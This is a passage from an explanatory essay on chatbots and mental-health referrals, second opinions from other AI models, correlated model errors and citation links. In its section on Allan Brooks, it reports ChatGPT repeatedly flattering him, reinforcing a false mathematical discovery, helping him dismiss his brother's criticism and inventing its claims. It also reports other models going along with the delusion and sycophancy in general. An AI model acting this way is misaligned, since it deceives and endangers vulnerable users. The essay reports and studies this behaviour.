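Graupensperger and colleagues report the second result as 30% lower odds of suicidal thoughts recurring. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the chance itself fell by less than 30%. It fell by a quarter, or 5.6 percentage points. If the calls caused the whole drop, they prevented a recurrence for one in every 18 people the clinicians reached.

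The calls may not have caused all of it. The company didn't choose at random whom to reach, and someone who answers an unknown number and talks about suicide may be readier for help than someone who doesn't answer. People who were more confident that treatment would work were more likely to answer. The researchers, who all work for Spring Health, adjusted for this confidence but not for whether people had a supportive partner or a private place to take the call.

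Two details suggest that the benefit is at least partly real. The company reached people at immediate risk more often, which should make the people who answered look worse as a group. The people who answered also had more appointments, and so probably more chances to report suicidal thoughts again. Among the lower-risk people who didn't answer, 32% still booked an appointment within 72 hours. If the voicemail or email prompted them, the comparison underestimates the whole programme's effect.

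Spring Health could get closer to an answer without withholding calls from anyone. Some people complete the questionnaire when the clinicians happen to be busy, and they presumably wait longer for a call. If people flagged at busy and quiet times were otherwise alike, comparing how they fared would give much better evidence than comparing people who answered the call with those who didn't.

The company's patients also had unusually easy access to care. Their employers paid for 6 to 24 therapy sessions a year, and the first appointment was usually available within two days. Most patients attended an appointment whether or not a clinician had reached them. The overall share was 93.3% according to the paper's text and 87.5% according to a table note. An operator with no therapists of its own could make the same phone call but couldn't provide the appointment that follows. A general chatbot company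 also usually doesn't have the user's phone number or emergency contact, and would need consent to use them.

### Why a familiar clinician is easier to reach

Many people who call a crisis line don't reach ongoing care, even though they have already taken a step that most chatbot users don't. In a 2007 study by Madelyn Gould and colleagues, 35% of suicidal callers given a new mental health referral had made or kept an appointment two to four weeks later.

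Gould, Munfakh and colleagues, in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2012), then interviewed 654 callers, of whom 376 had been suicidal, about two weeks after their call. Some 42% had followed a referral of some kind. That average hides a large difference:

| Referral | Followed it |
|---|---|
| To a current or previous mental health provider | 66.7% |
| To a new mental health service | 15.8% |

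Scheduling could explain part of this gap, since someone with a current therapist may already have had a session booked for the following week, while a new clinic may have a waiting list longer than two weeks. Even so, a chatbot that recommends "a therapist" should first ask whether the user has one or has seen one they liked. Someone like Sophie Rottenberg, who hadn't told her therapist, needs to confide in a person they already see, and the chatbot could help them write the message.

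The 15.8% figure also makes the outcome look slightly worse than it was. About a quarter of callers who didn't follow their mental health referral found a comparable service themselves, so 51.6% of everyone with such a referral ended up using some mental health care. But most of those people were already in treatment. Only 26.1% of callers who weren't in treatment when they called used a mental health service afterwards.

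More than half of those who didn't get care said they thought the problem would pass or they could handle it themselves. A third gave financial reasons, which were more common among suicidal callers (41.2%) than among other callers in crisis (23.2%). Better software can explain insurance or find a free clinic, but it can't make treatment affordable. Gould and colleagues interviewed only about half the eligible callers, and those who avoided the interviews may well have avoided clinics too.

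### What a warm handoff could add

A warm handoff could make a new clinician less of a stranger, but the evidence for it is indirect because none of these studies compared it with a cold referral. People follow advice more often after speaking to someone at NHS 111, they return to clinicians they know, and those who talk to a Spring Health clinician start treatment sooner. Differences between the people involved could partly explain each of these findings.

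Staffing also limits what a handoff can achieve. Suppose 16% of users follow a cold referral to a new service, and a warm handoff would double that to 32%. If a counsellor is free for only half of the users and the rest get a cold referral, the overall rate rises only to 24%. If users wait 20 minutes for a counsellor, many will leave, and some may conclude that nobody wants to talk to them. When nobody is free, the chatbot should say so and offer to book a call for a definite time.

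When a counsellor is available, a service could test the handoff fairly by offering half of the users who agree to get help an immediate conversation with the counsellor, and the other half a booking link. It would then count how many in each group attended an appointment within a month. People in immediate danger should go straight to the counsellor and stay out of the trial. The result would show whether handoffs justify their cost, which nobody can work out from the number of successful transfers alone.

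In either group, the chatbot could also ask a few days later whether the user managed to book an appointment. The answers would show where people get stuck, and the chatbot could offer another option to anyone who lost the number or found the clinic full.

### Keeping a person involved in digital therapy

Some users will stay with software because they prefer it or because no therapist is available. A person can still support them, for example by sending a weekly message or phoning to ask how the exercises are going. Researchers call a programme with this kind of support "guided".

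Guidance adds a small benefit, on average, to online therapy for depression. *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Karyotaki and colleagues, 2021) pooled the individual records of 9,751 people from 39 trials. At the end of treatment, people in guided programmes scored 0.8 points lower on a 27-point depression scale than those in unguided ones. Six and twelve months after the trials began, there was no clear difference. Guidance made little difference to people who started with mild symptoms, but more to those whose depression was at least moderate.

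Those programmes mostly consisted of fixed lessons, which can't reply when someone is stuck or losing interest. A chatbot can, so it may provide some of what a human guide used to add. But it may also be easier to ignore than a person who expects to hear from you. The Therabot trial can't show whether adding a human guide would help, because staff supervised all of its users. To find out, researchers would have to give everyone the same chatbot and emergency cover, and assign a human guide to half of them.

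Until someone does that, a service with few clinicians should give most of their time to people who begin with moderate or severe symptoms. People with mild symptoms can start on their own, as long as the software checks their symptoms regularly and books them a call if they get worse.

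## Asking a second AI model

Someone who can't reach a clinician, or doesn't want one, can put a question to another company's chatbot in seconds. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from near Toronto, did this in May 2025, after ChatGPT had convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Over three weeks and some 300 hours of conversation, he had asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it had reassured him every time. When he described the work to Google's Gemini, it put the chance that his discovery was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)", and he stopped believing in it. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman's August 2025 New York Times article about him.

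### Why Gemini gave Brooks two different answers

Brooks had asked Gemini once before. According to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), his first prompts were leading, and Gemini replied that if the theory held up, he would be a modern-day Einstein. ChatGPT agreed, which comforted him for a while. On 24 May he opened a new chat and asked more neutrally what the odds were that such a framework was wrong, supposing someone had created one. This time Gemini rejected it. ChatGPT defended the theory, so Brooks spent half an hour copying each chatbot's replies to the other until ChatGPT admitted that it had made everything up.

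The same product had flattered Brooks and then corrected him within the month, so switching brands wasn't enough. Hill and Freedman's test suggests the same. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT and had them write the next reply. Wherever in the conversation the two models started, they went along with the story much as ChatGPT had. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

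Pasting in a conversation can lead a second chatbot to repeat the first one's error, and so can a one-line leading question. Newer models vary in how susceptible they are to this. The news site 404 Media reported on an April 2026 study in which researchers posed as a delusional user in conversations with five models. The models differed in how risky their replies were, and the safer ones became more cautious as the conversation went on.

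Brooks's case shows that a second chatbot can dispel a belief that the first one built up. It can't show how often that happens, because someone whose second chatbot agreed with the first may never find out that anything was wrong. Brooks also had doubts before he asked Gemini. He had written to dozens of researchers and almost none had replied, so he might eventually have recovered without it.

The people around Brooks hadn't changed his mind. His friends were enthusiastic, and when his brother told him to snap out of it, ChatGPT helped Brooks explain the criticism away. Gemini could at least answer each of ChatGPT's technical rebuttals as soon as Brooks pasted it in, which few people in his brother's position could do.

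Anyone who wants an independent answer should therefore start a new chat, give the facts without the first chatbot's conclusion, and ask how likely the claim is to be true and how to check it. They should also turn off the chatbot's memory, because a new ChatGPT conversation may draw on old ones, as Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed Brooks's transcript, points out. With memory off, a new chat with the same chatbot may provide much of the benefit of asking a second model. The new chat should still include all the relevant facts, because a model that isn't told about a user's blood thinner may give worse advice than the first.

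### Products that consult several models

Some products now send a question to several models, so the user doesn't have to copy text between them. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched Model Council in February 2026. It sends one question to three models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0, and another model combines their answers and marks where they differ, according to *Perplexity Launches “Model Council” to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models*. Analytics Insight's *Perplexity Rolls Out Model Council to Compare AI Answers and Improve Trust* adds that users can open each model's full answer.

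In March 2026, Microsoft added two such features to Researcher, the part of its Copilot assistant that writes long reports. One, also called Model Council, has a GPT model and a Claude model each write a complete report. Microsoft says users get both, plus a summary of where they agree and what each adds. The other, Critique, has one model draft a report and another check its sources, fill gaps and tighten its claims before the user sees it.

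| Arrangement | What the second model reads | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting into another chatbot | Whatever the user copies across | Two separate answers |
| Perplexity's Model Council | The original question | A combined answer that marks disagreements, with the full answers a click away |
| Microsoft's Model Council | The original question | Two full reports and a summary |
| Microsoft's Critique | The first model's draft | One revised report |

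Critique is the least independent of these because the reviewer starts from the first model's draft, including its framing of the question. It also hides disagreement. If Claude deletes a claim GPT made, the user never learns that the two models differed about it.

*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a Microsoft blog post by gauravanand (2026), reports a test of Critique on 100 research tasks in ten fields, with GPT-5.2 as the grader. Critique scored 3.33 points higher than Researcher using a single model for breadth and depth, 3.04 higher for presentation and 2.58 higher for factual accuracy.

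The gains are modest, and they don't show that the reviewer has to be a different model. The post doesn't compare Critique with a version in which GPT reviews its own draft, so a second pass by any model might have produced much of the improvement. The grader is also a language model, and it may miss the same errors as the writer and the reviewer.

Few people in Brooks's position would come across these tools. Perplexity offers Model Council only to Max subscribers. Microsoft's version requires a Copilot licence and a place in an early-access programme, and Microsoft's *RM558538* (2026) still listed Critique as in development in August. Both companies aim the tools at people doing research for work, so someone with a worrying symptom or a grand theory will usually have to paste the conversation into a second model themselves, and will do so only if they already have doubts.

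### How often a second model repeats the first one's mistakes

Let *e* be the share of questions that each of two models gets wrong, and let *r* be the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if knowing that one model is wrong tells you nothing about the other, and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. Then:

chance that both are wrong = *e*² + *r* × *e*(1 − *e*)

The *e*² term is how often two unrelated models would both be wrong by chance, and the rest comes from weaknesses they share. If each model is wrong on 10% of questions, both are wrong on 1% when *r* is 0 and on 5.5% when *r* is 0.5. Dividing these rates by *e* gives the share of the first model's errors on which the second is also wrong, which is 10% when *r* is 0 and 55% when *r* is 0.5.

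Two models can both be wrong and still disagree, because they may choose different wrong answers. If *s* is the share of joint failures in which they give the *same* wrong answer, then:

share of the first model's errors that disagreement exposes = 1 − *s* × [*e* + *r*(1 − *e*)]

With *r* at 0.5 and *s* at 60%, that is 1 − 0.6 × 0.55, or 67%. The table varies the correlation while holding *e* at 10% and *s* at 60%.

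| Correlation between errors | First model's errors on which the second also fails | First model's errors exposed by disagreement | Chance that an answer is wrong when both models agree on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 94% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 83% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 67% | 3.7% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 51% | 5.3% |

At a correlation of 0.5, agreement between the models still cuts the chance of error from 10% to 3.7%. But someone who assumed the models were independent would estimate that chance at 0.7%, about a fifth of the true figure.

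Disagreement is harder to use. Out of 1,000 questions at a correlation of 0.5, the models give the same right answer to 855 and the same wrong answer to 33. They disagree on the other 112. The first model is right in 45 of those cases, the second in another 45, and neither in the remaining 22. A user who always switched to the second model's answer would be wrong as often as before, and one who flipped a coin would do no better. Disagreement only helps users who then check a source that can settle the question, such as a document or a pharmacist.

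### How correlated the models are

A correlation of about 0.5 is realistic for some everyday tasks. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 practical calculation problems and compared which problems each model got right. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, the least similar model, had correlations of about 0.38 to 0.54 with most of the others.

The 60% figure for *s* comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the subject. The study used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, against 33% by chance. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

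More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Choosing a model from a different company helped only a little. On the first leaderboard, after Kim and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, the share of joint errors on which two models gave the same answer was about two percentage points higher for models from the same company than for other pairs. A different brand name also doesn't guarantee different errors. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

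Newer models also tend to make the same errors as each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two chatbot replies was better, which is close to what a reviewing model does. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged 91% to 93% of 400 pairs correctly. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Five small open-weight models, which anyone can download, were right only 66% of the time, but their errors were less correlated, at 0.20.

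Hossain and colleagues convert a correlation into the number of independent judges that would supply as much information:

effective number of judges = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

Three models with a correlation of 0.56 provide as much evidence as 1.4 independent models. A product that shows three leading models in agreement therefore offers less than half the evidence it appears to. Because the judges had only two options, any two that were both wrong gave the same answer. Disagreement between two of these models would have exposed only about 40% of the first one's errors.

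The average correlation between leading models and small, dissimilar ones was only 0.07, but the benefit of pairing them also depends on how often each is wrong. For models with different error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, the chance that both are wrong is *e*₁*e*₂ + *r* × √[*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)]. The table applies this formula to 1,000 judgments by a leading model that is wrong 80 times.

| Second model | Errors it exposes, out of 80 | Right answers it disputes, out of 920 |
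|---|---|---|
| Another leading model (92% accurate, correlation 0.56) | 32 | 32 |
| A small open-weight model (66% accurate, correlation 0.07) | 44 | 304 |

The small model catches a few more mistakes, but seven in eight of its objections are false alarms, and users would soon learn to ignore them. A second opinion has to be both accurate and different from the first, but at present models tend to become more alike as they become more accurate.

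Some of the measured overlap in errors may come from mistakes in the tests' answer keys, because even perfect models would all be marked wrong on those questions. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the key barely changed the correlation among their small models, but those models were wrong so often that a few mistakes in the key would hardly matter. For a more accurate model that appears to fail on eight questions in 100, a key with three wrong answers in 100 could account for a large part of the apparent errors.

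Models' errors overlap at least as much in other fields. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Earlier research, on different events, typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Shared errors explain only part of that gap, because a vote also counts weak models' answers as much as strong ones'. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes couldn't identify which model was right.

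Checking how confident the models are doesn't reveal their shared mistakes either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave the same wrong answer to difficult science questions, both tended to be highly confident in it. The comparison covered only about 12 questions, but the chatbots that missed psychiatric emergencies also reported high confidence.

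None of these studies measured sycophancy, which all the models in *FIGS* showed. Sycophancy probably makes the overlap worse in personal conversations. If a user tells two chatbots the same one-sided story about a sister, both may well take the user's side, and their agreement would reflect the user's account more than the sister's actual behavior.

### Several models and a doctor

A 2025 study in *PNAS* by Nikolas Zöller and colleagues combined diagnoses from doctors and five language models on 2,133 written medical cases. Groups did better than individuals, both among models and among doctors, but groups that mixed the two did best. Doctors and models tended to make different mistakes, so when the models missed a diagnosis, a doctor often supplied it.

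The formula predicts this result. A doctor who is somewhat less accurate than a chatbot can still be the better second opinion because the doctor's errors overlap less with the chatbot's. However, the study combined the diagnoses by a fixed rule, while a real patient who gets different answers from a chatbot and a doctor has to decide between them. The cases were also written summaries that already contained the important facts.

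Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, also from 2025, uses one model to play a panel of five roles, including one that argues against the leading diagnosis. It diagnosed 85.5% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 78.6% for OpenAI's o3 without the panel. This suggests that structured debate between roles played by one model can improve its diagnoses, but it isn't evidence about consulting different models. Nor does it prove that a panel of AI models beats doctors, as is sometimes claimed. The 21 doctors in the comparison averaged 20%, but they had to work without colleagues, reference books or search engines, a severe handicap on cases chosen for being puzzling.

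### What people do when the answers conflict

A correct second opinion doesn't help if the user ignores it. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested this with 348 people in Japan. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. For each one, they answered alone, saw advice from one, three or five AIs that were each right 70% of the time, and then gave a final answer.

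In two of the three tasks, three advisers were better than one. Average accuracy in the income task was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. Five advisers gave no significant improvement over one in any task.

The more useful result concerns what happened when one of three advisers dissented. The table shows the income task, where the effect was largest.

| | All three AIs agreed | One AI dissented |
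|---|---|---|
| People who were wrong switched to the majority's right answer | 90% | 46% |
| People who were right kept their answer against a wrong majority | 21% | 60% |

When one AI dissented, people were much better at resisting bad advice from the majority but much worse at accepting good advice. The dissent seems to have encouraged people to keep their own answer more than it helped them see who was right. When the person initially disagreed with the majority of the AIs, final accuracy was 57% if the AIs were unanimous and 51% if one dissented. Tsuchiya and Baba didn't assign the dissent at random, so the cases that split the AIs may have been harder. They used simple statistical models as advisers, chosen for their varied predictions, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations. Real chatbots would probably agree more often, including when they were wrong.

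*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found the same trade-off in randomised experiments. People who saw a second opinion on every case relied less on wrong AI advice but also rejected more correct advice. Second opinions from other people and from another AI had similar effects. Results were better when people could choose whether to ask for a second opinion, but only if the second opinions agreed fairly often with the first AI.

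People also tend to side with whichever adviser agrees with them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran a trivia tournament in which teams of experienced players answered a question, saw answers from two AIs, and then gave a final answer. Overall, the teams' accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%, and they failed to adopt a correct AI answer in only 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped. But when one of the AIs had repeated the team's own wrong answer, that rate rose to 64.5%.

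That is a serious problem for someone like Brooks. If a person with a cherished theory asks two chatbots and gets one yes and one no, he already prefers the yes. He could also keep asking until a chatbot agreed, and Brooks's first approach to Gemini shows how easily a hopeful question can produce the answer the person wants.

The teams got better at choosing between two AIs that disagreed, picking the right one 27.1% of the time early in the tournament and 75.0% later on. Unlike most chatbot users, they could see which AIs got questions right and pick their teammates accordingly. Someone who asks two chatbots about a rash or a pension may not find out which was right for months, if ever.

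Gor and colleagues also found that players trusted an AI's explanation more when it contained quotations or repeated the question's wording, though coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right. Following the AI with the higher stated confidence was right only 52.3% of the time. Explanations that cited particular clues from the question made players 12% more likely to give up a wrong answer. A side-by-side product should therefore leave out confidence scores and show the specific fact on which the two answers disagree. Users given two polished essays with different conclusions are mostly left to choose the more agreeable one, but they can resolve the disagreement if they see that one answer is based on taking a drug daily and the other on taking it weekly.

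For most questions, the best design is probably a button that sends another model the facts of the case in neutral wording, without the earlier conversation. Users who press it have at least begun to doubt, and the experiments suggest that people handle a second opinion better when they chose to get it. But Brooks's friends, who were also caught up in his discovery, would never have pressed it. Where a mistake could be serious and hard to undo, such as stopping a medicine or putting savings into an invention, the software should ask the second model without waiting for the user. It should interrupt only if the answers conflict, and show the user who or what could settle the question.

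Many personal questions have no single correct answer. Two models may disagree about whether a woman should leave her husband because their answers give different weight to loyalty and independence, without either being wrong. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research showing that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion, so a user will probably accept the reply that matches what they already wanted to do. A second model is more useful if the wife asks it to make her husband's case, but it would still have only her description of him, while a friend who knows them both would have more information.

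## Linking to sources

If two chatbots give different doses for a medicine, the user can settle the question by checking the manufacturer's leaflet. Many chatbots now link to such documents, usually with a small number or a website's name after a sentence.

Such a link works as a check only if it opens, the user reads the page, and the page supports the sentence. A link to a crisis line only has to lead to the right service. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, adds that the source must suit the user's situation. For example, a trial in healthy young men may fully support a sentence about a drug but be of little use to a pregnant woman.

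### How a chatbot attaches a link

A chatbot that searches before it answers goes through roughly these steps:

1. The model decides whether the question needs a search.
2. It writes one or more queries, and a search engine returns a list of pages.
3. The model reads text from those pages and may search again with a narrower query.
4. It writes an answer and marks which page each part came from. The app turns the marks into links.

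Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. A medical service can use a fixed library of trusted texts instead of the web. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes how software cuts these texts into short passages and retrieves those closest in meaning to the question.

Other systems first have the model write an answer from what it learned in training, then search for pages that match it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues built one for an experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025). They entered each ChatGPT answer into Google and attached the top result or the top five.

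This method can produce links that contradict the answer, because a search engine looks for pages on the same topic. Suppose a chatbot writes from memory that an allergy pill doesn't cause drowsiness. A search for that sentence may well return a reputable hospital's page that lists drowsiness among the pill's common side effects. Anyone who trusts the link without opening it is worse off than if the chatbot had given none.

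Searching first makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it. The model can mix information from the search results with information from its training, or put a link after the wrong sentence.

Many answers have no links because the model never searched. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 people. ChatGPT had searched the web in about 6% of its turns, though the share was rising, and it searched less often for health questions than for travel questions. Search rates also varied by model. When the researchers sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models, GPT-5.3 searched the web in response to 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in response to 825.

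### Whether the page supports the claim

The best-known test for medical answers is SourceCheckup, from *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 400 pages each from the Mayo Clinic's website, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. GPT-4 wrote a question from each page, and the researchers asked five models all 1,200 questions, requesting sources. GPT-4 then split the answers into single statements and checked each one against every source in the same answer. Its results matched the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time, about as often as the doctors matched each other.

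Four of the models had no access to the web and wrote addresses from memory. Between 31% and 59% of their links didn't open. When GPT-4 had web search, 99% of its links opened, but its sources supported only 69% of its statements, and only 54% of its answers had support for every statement.

Users could see some of those failures, because GPT-4 with search gave no sources in over 20% of its answers. If all of those answers counted as unsupported, about two-thirds of the answers with sources were fully supported. Close to 80% of answers were fully supported for questions from the Mayo Clinic's pages, compared with around 30% for questions from Reddit, which are much more like what people ask a chatbot.

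These models date from January 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to today's chatbots. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran a more recent study of news answers with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In it, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages, and journalists judged more than 3,000 answers.

According to the EBU's press release, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers, while 20% had major factual errors. In the full report by the EBU and BBC, 72% of Gemini's answers had serious sourcing problems, compared with under 25% for each of the other three assistants. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 17%, so the overall rate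 of 31% doesn't describe any of the four very well. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in a BBC study in February 2025 to 37% in the comparable part of the new study.

The newest measurements suggest that fake links are now rare but that support is still patchy. Amani and colleagues found that only 1% to 2% of the addresses the chatbots cited were inventions. They also split the answers that used a search into single claims and had a language model compare each claim with the pages:

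- The link directly after the claim supported 30% to 46% of claims, depending on the platform.
- Other links in the same answer supported some of the rest.
- For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, pages that the chatbot had found but not cited supported another 14% to 53%.
- At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any page the chatbot had found.

So a reader who opens the nearest link will, more often than not, not find the claim there. The claim may still be true, and another page may well support it. But the claims without any support were the least accurate. In ChatGPT's answers, they scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims the nearest link supported. The comparison relies on ratings by small models from the same company as each chatbot, though their ratings of support agreed with human readers' 93% of the time.

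Users can't pick an accurate chatbot by counting links. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models instructed to cite their sources. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers, and 85.0% of its answers were correct. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of its answers, but 93.7% of its answers were correct. Across the six models, the relationship between citation rate and accuracy was weak enough to be due to chance.

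### Whether anyone opens the link

People rarely click on the sources in Google's AI summaries, which appear above the ordinary search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults, and 12,593 of their searches produced a summary. They clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits and in 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

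The true figure is probably a little above 1%, because the researchers recorded only the first three links in each summary and reran the searches some weeks later. The difference between 8% and 15% may partly reflect the kind of search, since long questions produce summaries more often than short ones. But the summaries themselves seem to reduce clicks. The trade news site PPC Land mentions a randomised experiment with 1,065 people in which showing the summaries cut visits to publishers' sites by 39.8%.

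The best data on chatbots come from *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026), which tracked American households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. A visit to an outside website accompanied 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Over those ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it. In a British survey that Reeves (2026) discusses in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. That fits the browsing data quite well if they meant they had ever done so.

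AI companies seem to have expected this. *Court Filing Quotes OpenAI Engineer* (Southern, 2026) describes a court brief that quotes an OpenAI engineer as saying users "won't click" links. The brief also cites Microsoft data showing lower click rates in Bing Chat than in ordinary search. Parties to a lawsuit choose quotations that suit their case, but this one agrees with the independent evidence.

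The 5.4% figure understates how willing chatbot users are to open sources, because many of those sessions had none. An earlier version of the same study, described by PPC Land, found that 1.2% of messages from logged-in users led to a visit. If 6% of messages triggered a search, as in the donated conversations, and every visit came from one of those messages, 20% of the answers based on a search led to a visit. If 15% of messages triggered a search, the rate would be 8%. Both are rough estimates that combine data on different people, and they include visits to shop or use a tool, but they are well above 1%.

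A low click rate also doesn't necessarily mean that source links have failed. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg doesn't need a source, and someone who recognises an answer they had forgotten has already checked it. Others may check in a separate search, which doesn't count as a click. People may also learn which questions a chatbot handles well. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of browsing in which people cut back on web searches only after about 20 weeks with a chatbot. The researchers suggest that people spent those weeks double-checking its answers.

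That defence works only if people open links when an answer is doubtful. Some professionals do check sources. A Dutch doctor interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* uses Perplexity because it shows its sources, and looks at which ones it has used. But in an experiment with ordinary users, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that people opened sources no more often when the AI was wrong. When the answer came without an explanation, they opened sources for 28.2% of right answers and 27.9% of wrong ones. To find out whether its links work, a company should therefore measure how often people click them in answers it knows to be faulty, or in answers about drug doses and legal deadlines, instead of averaging over all answers.

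### What links do to people's beliefs

Links can make an answer more convincing even when they have nothing to do with it. Ding and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each, on any topic, and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations and others saw one or five. Some of the people shown citations got irrelevant links, taken from earlier participants' questions. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. Irrelevant citations also raised trust, though by less, and five citations raised it no more than one.

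People probably missed most of the irrelevant links because they checked so few answers. Participants only had to hold the mouse over a citation's number to see its web address. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 did this at least once, but they did it for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). When people had checked an answer's irrelevant citations, they trusted it no more than answers without citations.

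The experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had a more encouraging result. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants also saw answers from an AI called Theta, half of which were wrong. Each of Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The table shows how often participants' final answers were correct.

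| What came with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Sources on their own helped people both when the AI's answer was right and when it was wrong, and cut the share who accepted a wrong answer from 78.2% to 68.2%. An explanation made people more likely to accept the AI's answer in either case.

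The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had checked that their links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a person who opened one could discover that Theta was wrong, which an irrelevant link wouldn't allow. The measures also differed, since Ding and colleagues asked people how much they trusted an answer, while Kim, Vaughan and colleagues recorded which answer people chose. When Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked about confidence, sources raised it even for wrong answers, from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Links seem to make people feel surer, and good ones also give some people a reason to change their minds.

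Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Most people who opened a source still answered incorrectly, although the pages tended to be accurate. The dermatology doctors described earlier had a similar weakness, since they mostly gave up a right answer when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong one.

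### How many errors readers catch

A simple calculation combines these rates:

errors caught = answers with an unsupported claim × share of readers who open the link × share of those who notice the problem

Suppose 1,000 people each get an answer from a chatbot, 300 of the answers contain a claim that the linked page doesn't support, and 2% of readers open the link. Then about six of the 300 people with a faulty answer open the link, so readers catch at most about six of the errors. The other 294 people have a faulty answer that looks more credible because it has a source.

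Even six is optimistic, because it requires everyone who opens a link to find the problem. The table shows the results under different assumptions. The 40% is close to the accuracy of people who opened a source when Theta was wrong. The higher opening rates are close to those in experiments by Ding and colleagues (10%) and Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (26%).

| Assumption | Calculation | Errors caught, out of 300 |
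|---|---|---|
| 2% open the link and all of them notice | 300 × 0.02 × 1.0 | 6 |
| 2% open the link and 40% of them notice | 300 × 0.02 × 0.4 | 2 |
| 10% open the link and 40% of them notice | 300 × 0.10 × 0.4 | 12 |
| 26% open the link and 40% of them notice | 300 × 0.26 × 0.4 | 31 |
| Software checks every claim and catches 80% of the errors | 300 × 0.8 | 240 |

The calculation also assumes one link per answer. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of four AI search engines, found that they averaged about 7 to 15 sources per answer. If only one of eight links has a problem and the reader opens one at random, the six errors fall to fewer than one.

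A low click rate does less damage when many people see the same text. If 10,000 people see one of Google's summaries and 1% open a source, 100 people could spot an error, and a single complaint could lead Google to correct the summary for everyone. An answer in a private chat usually has only one reader, so no one else will check it if that person doesn't.

### Making the sources easier to use

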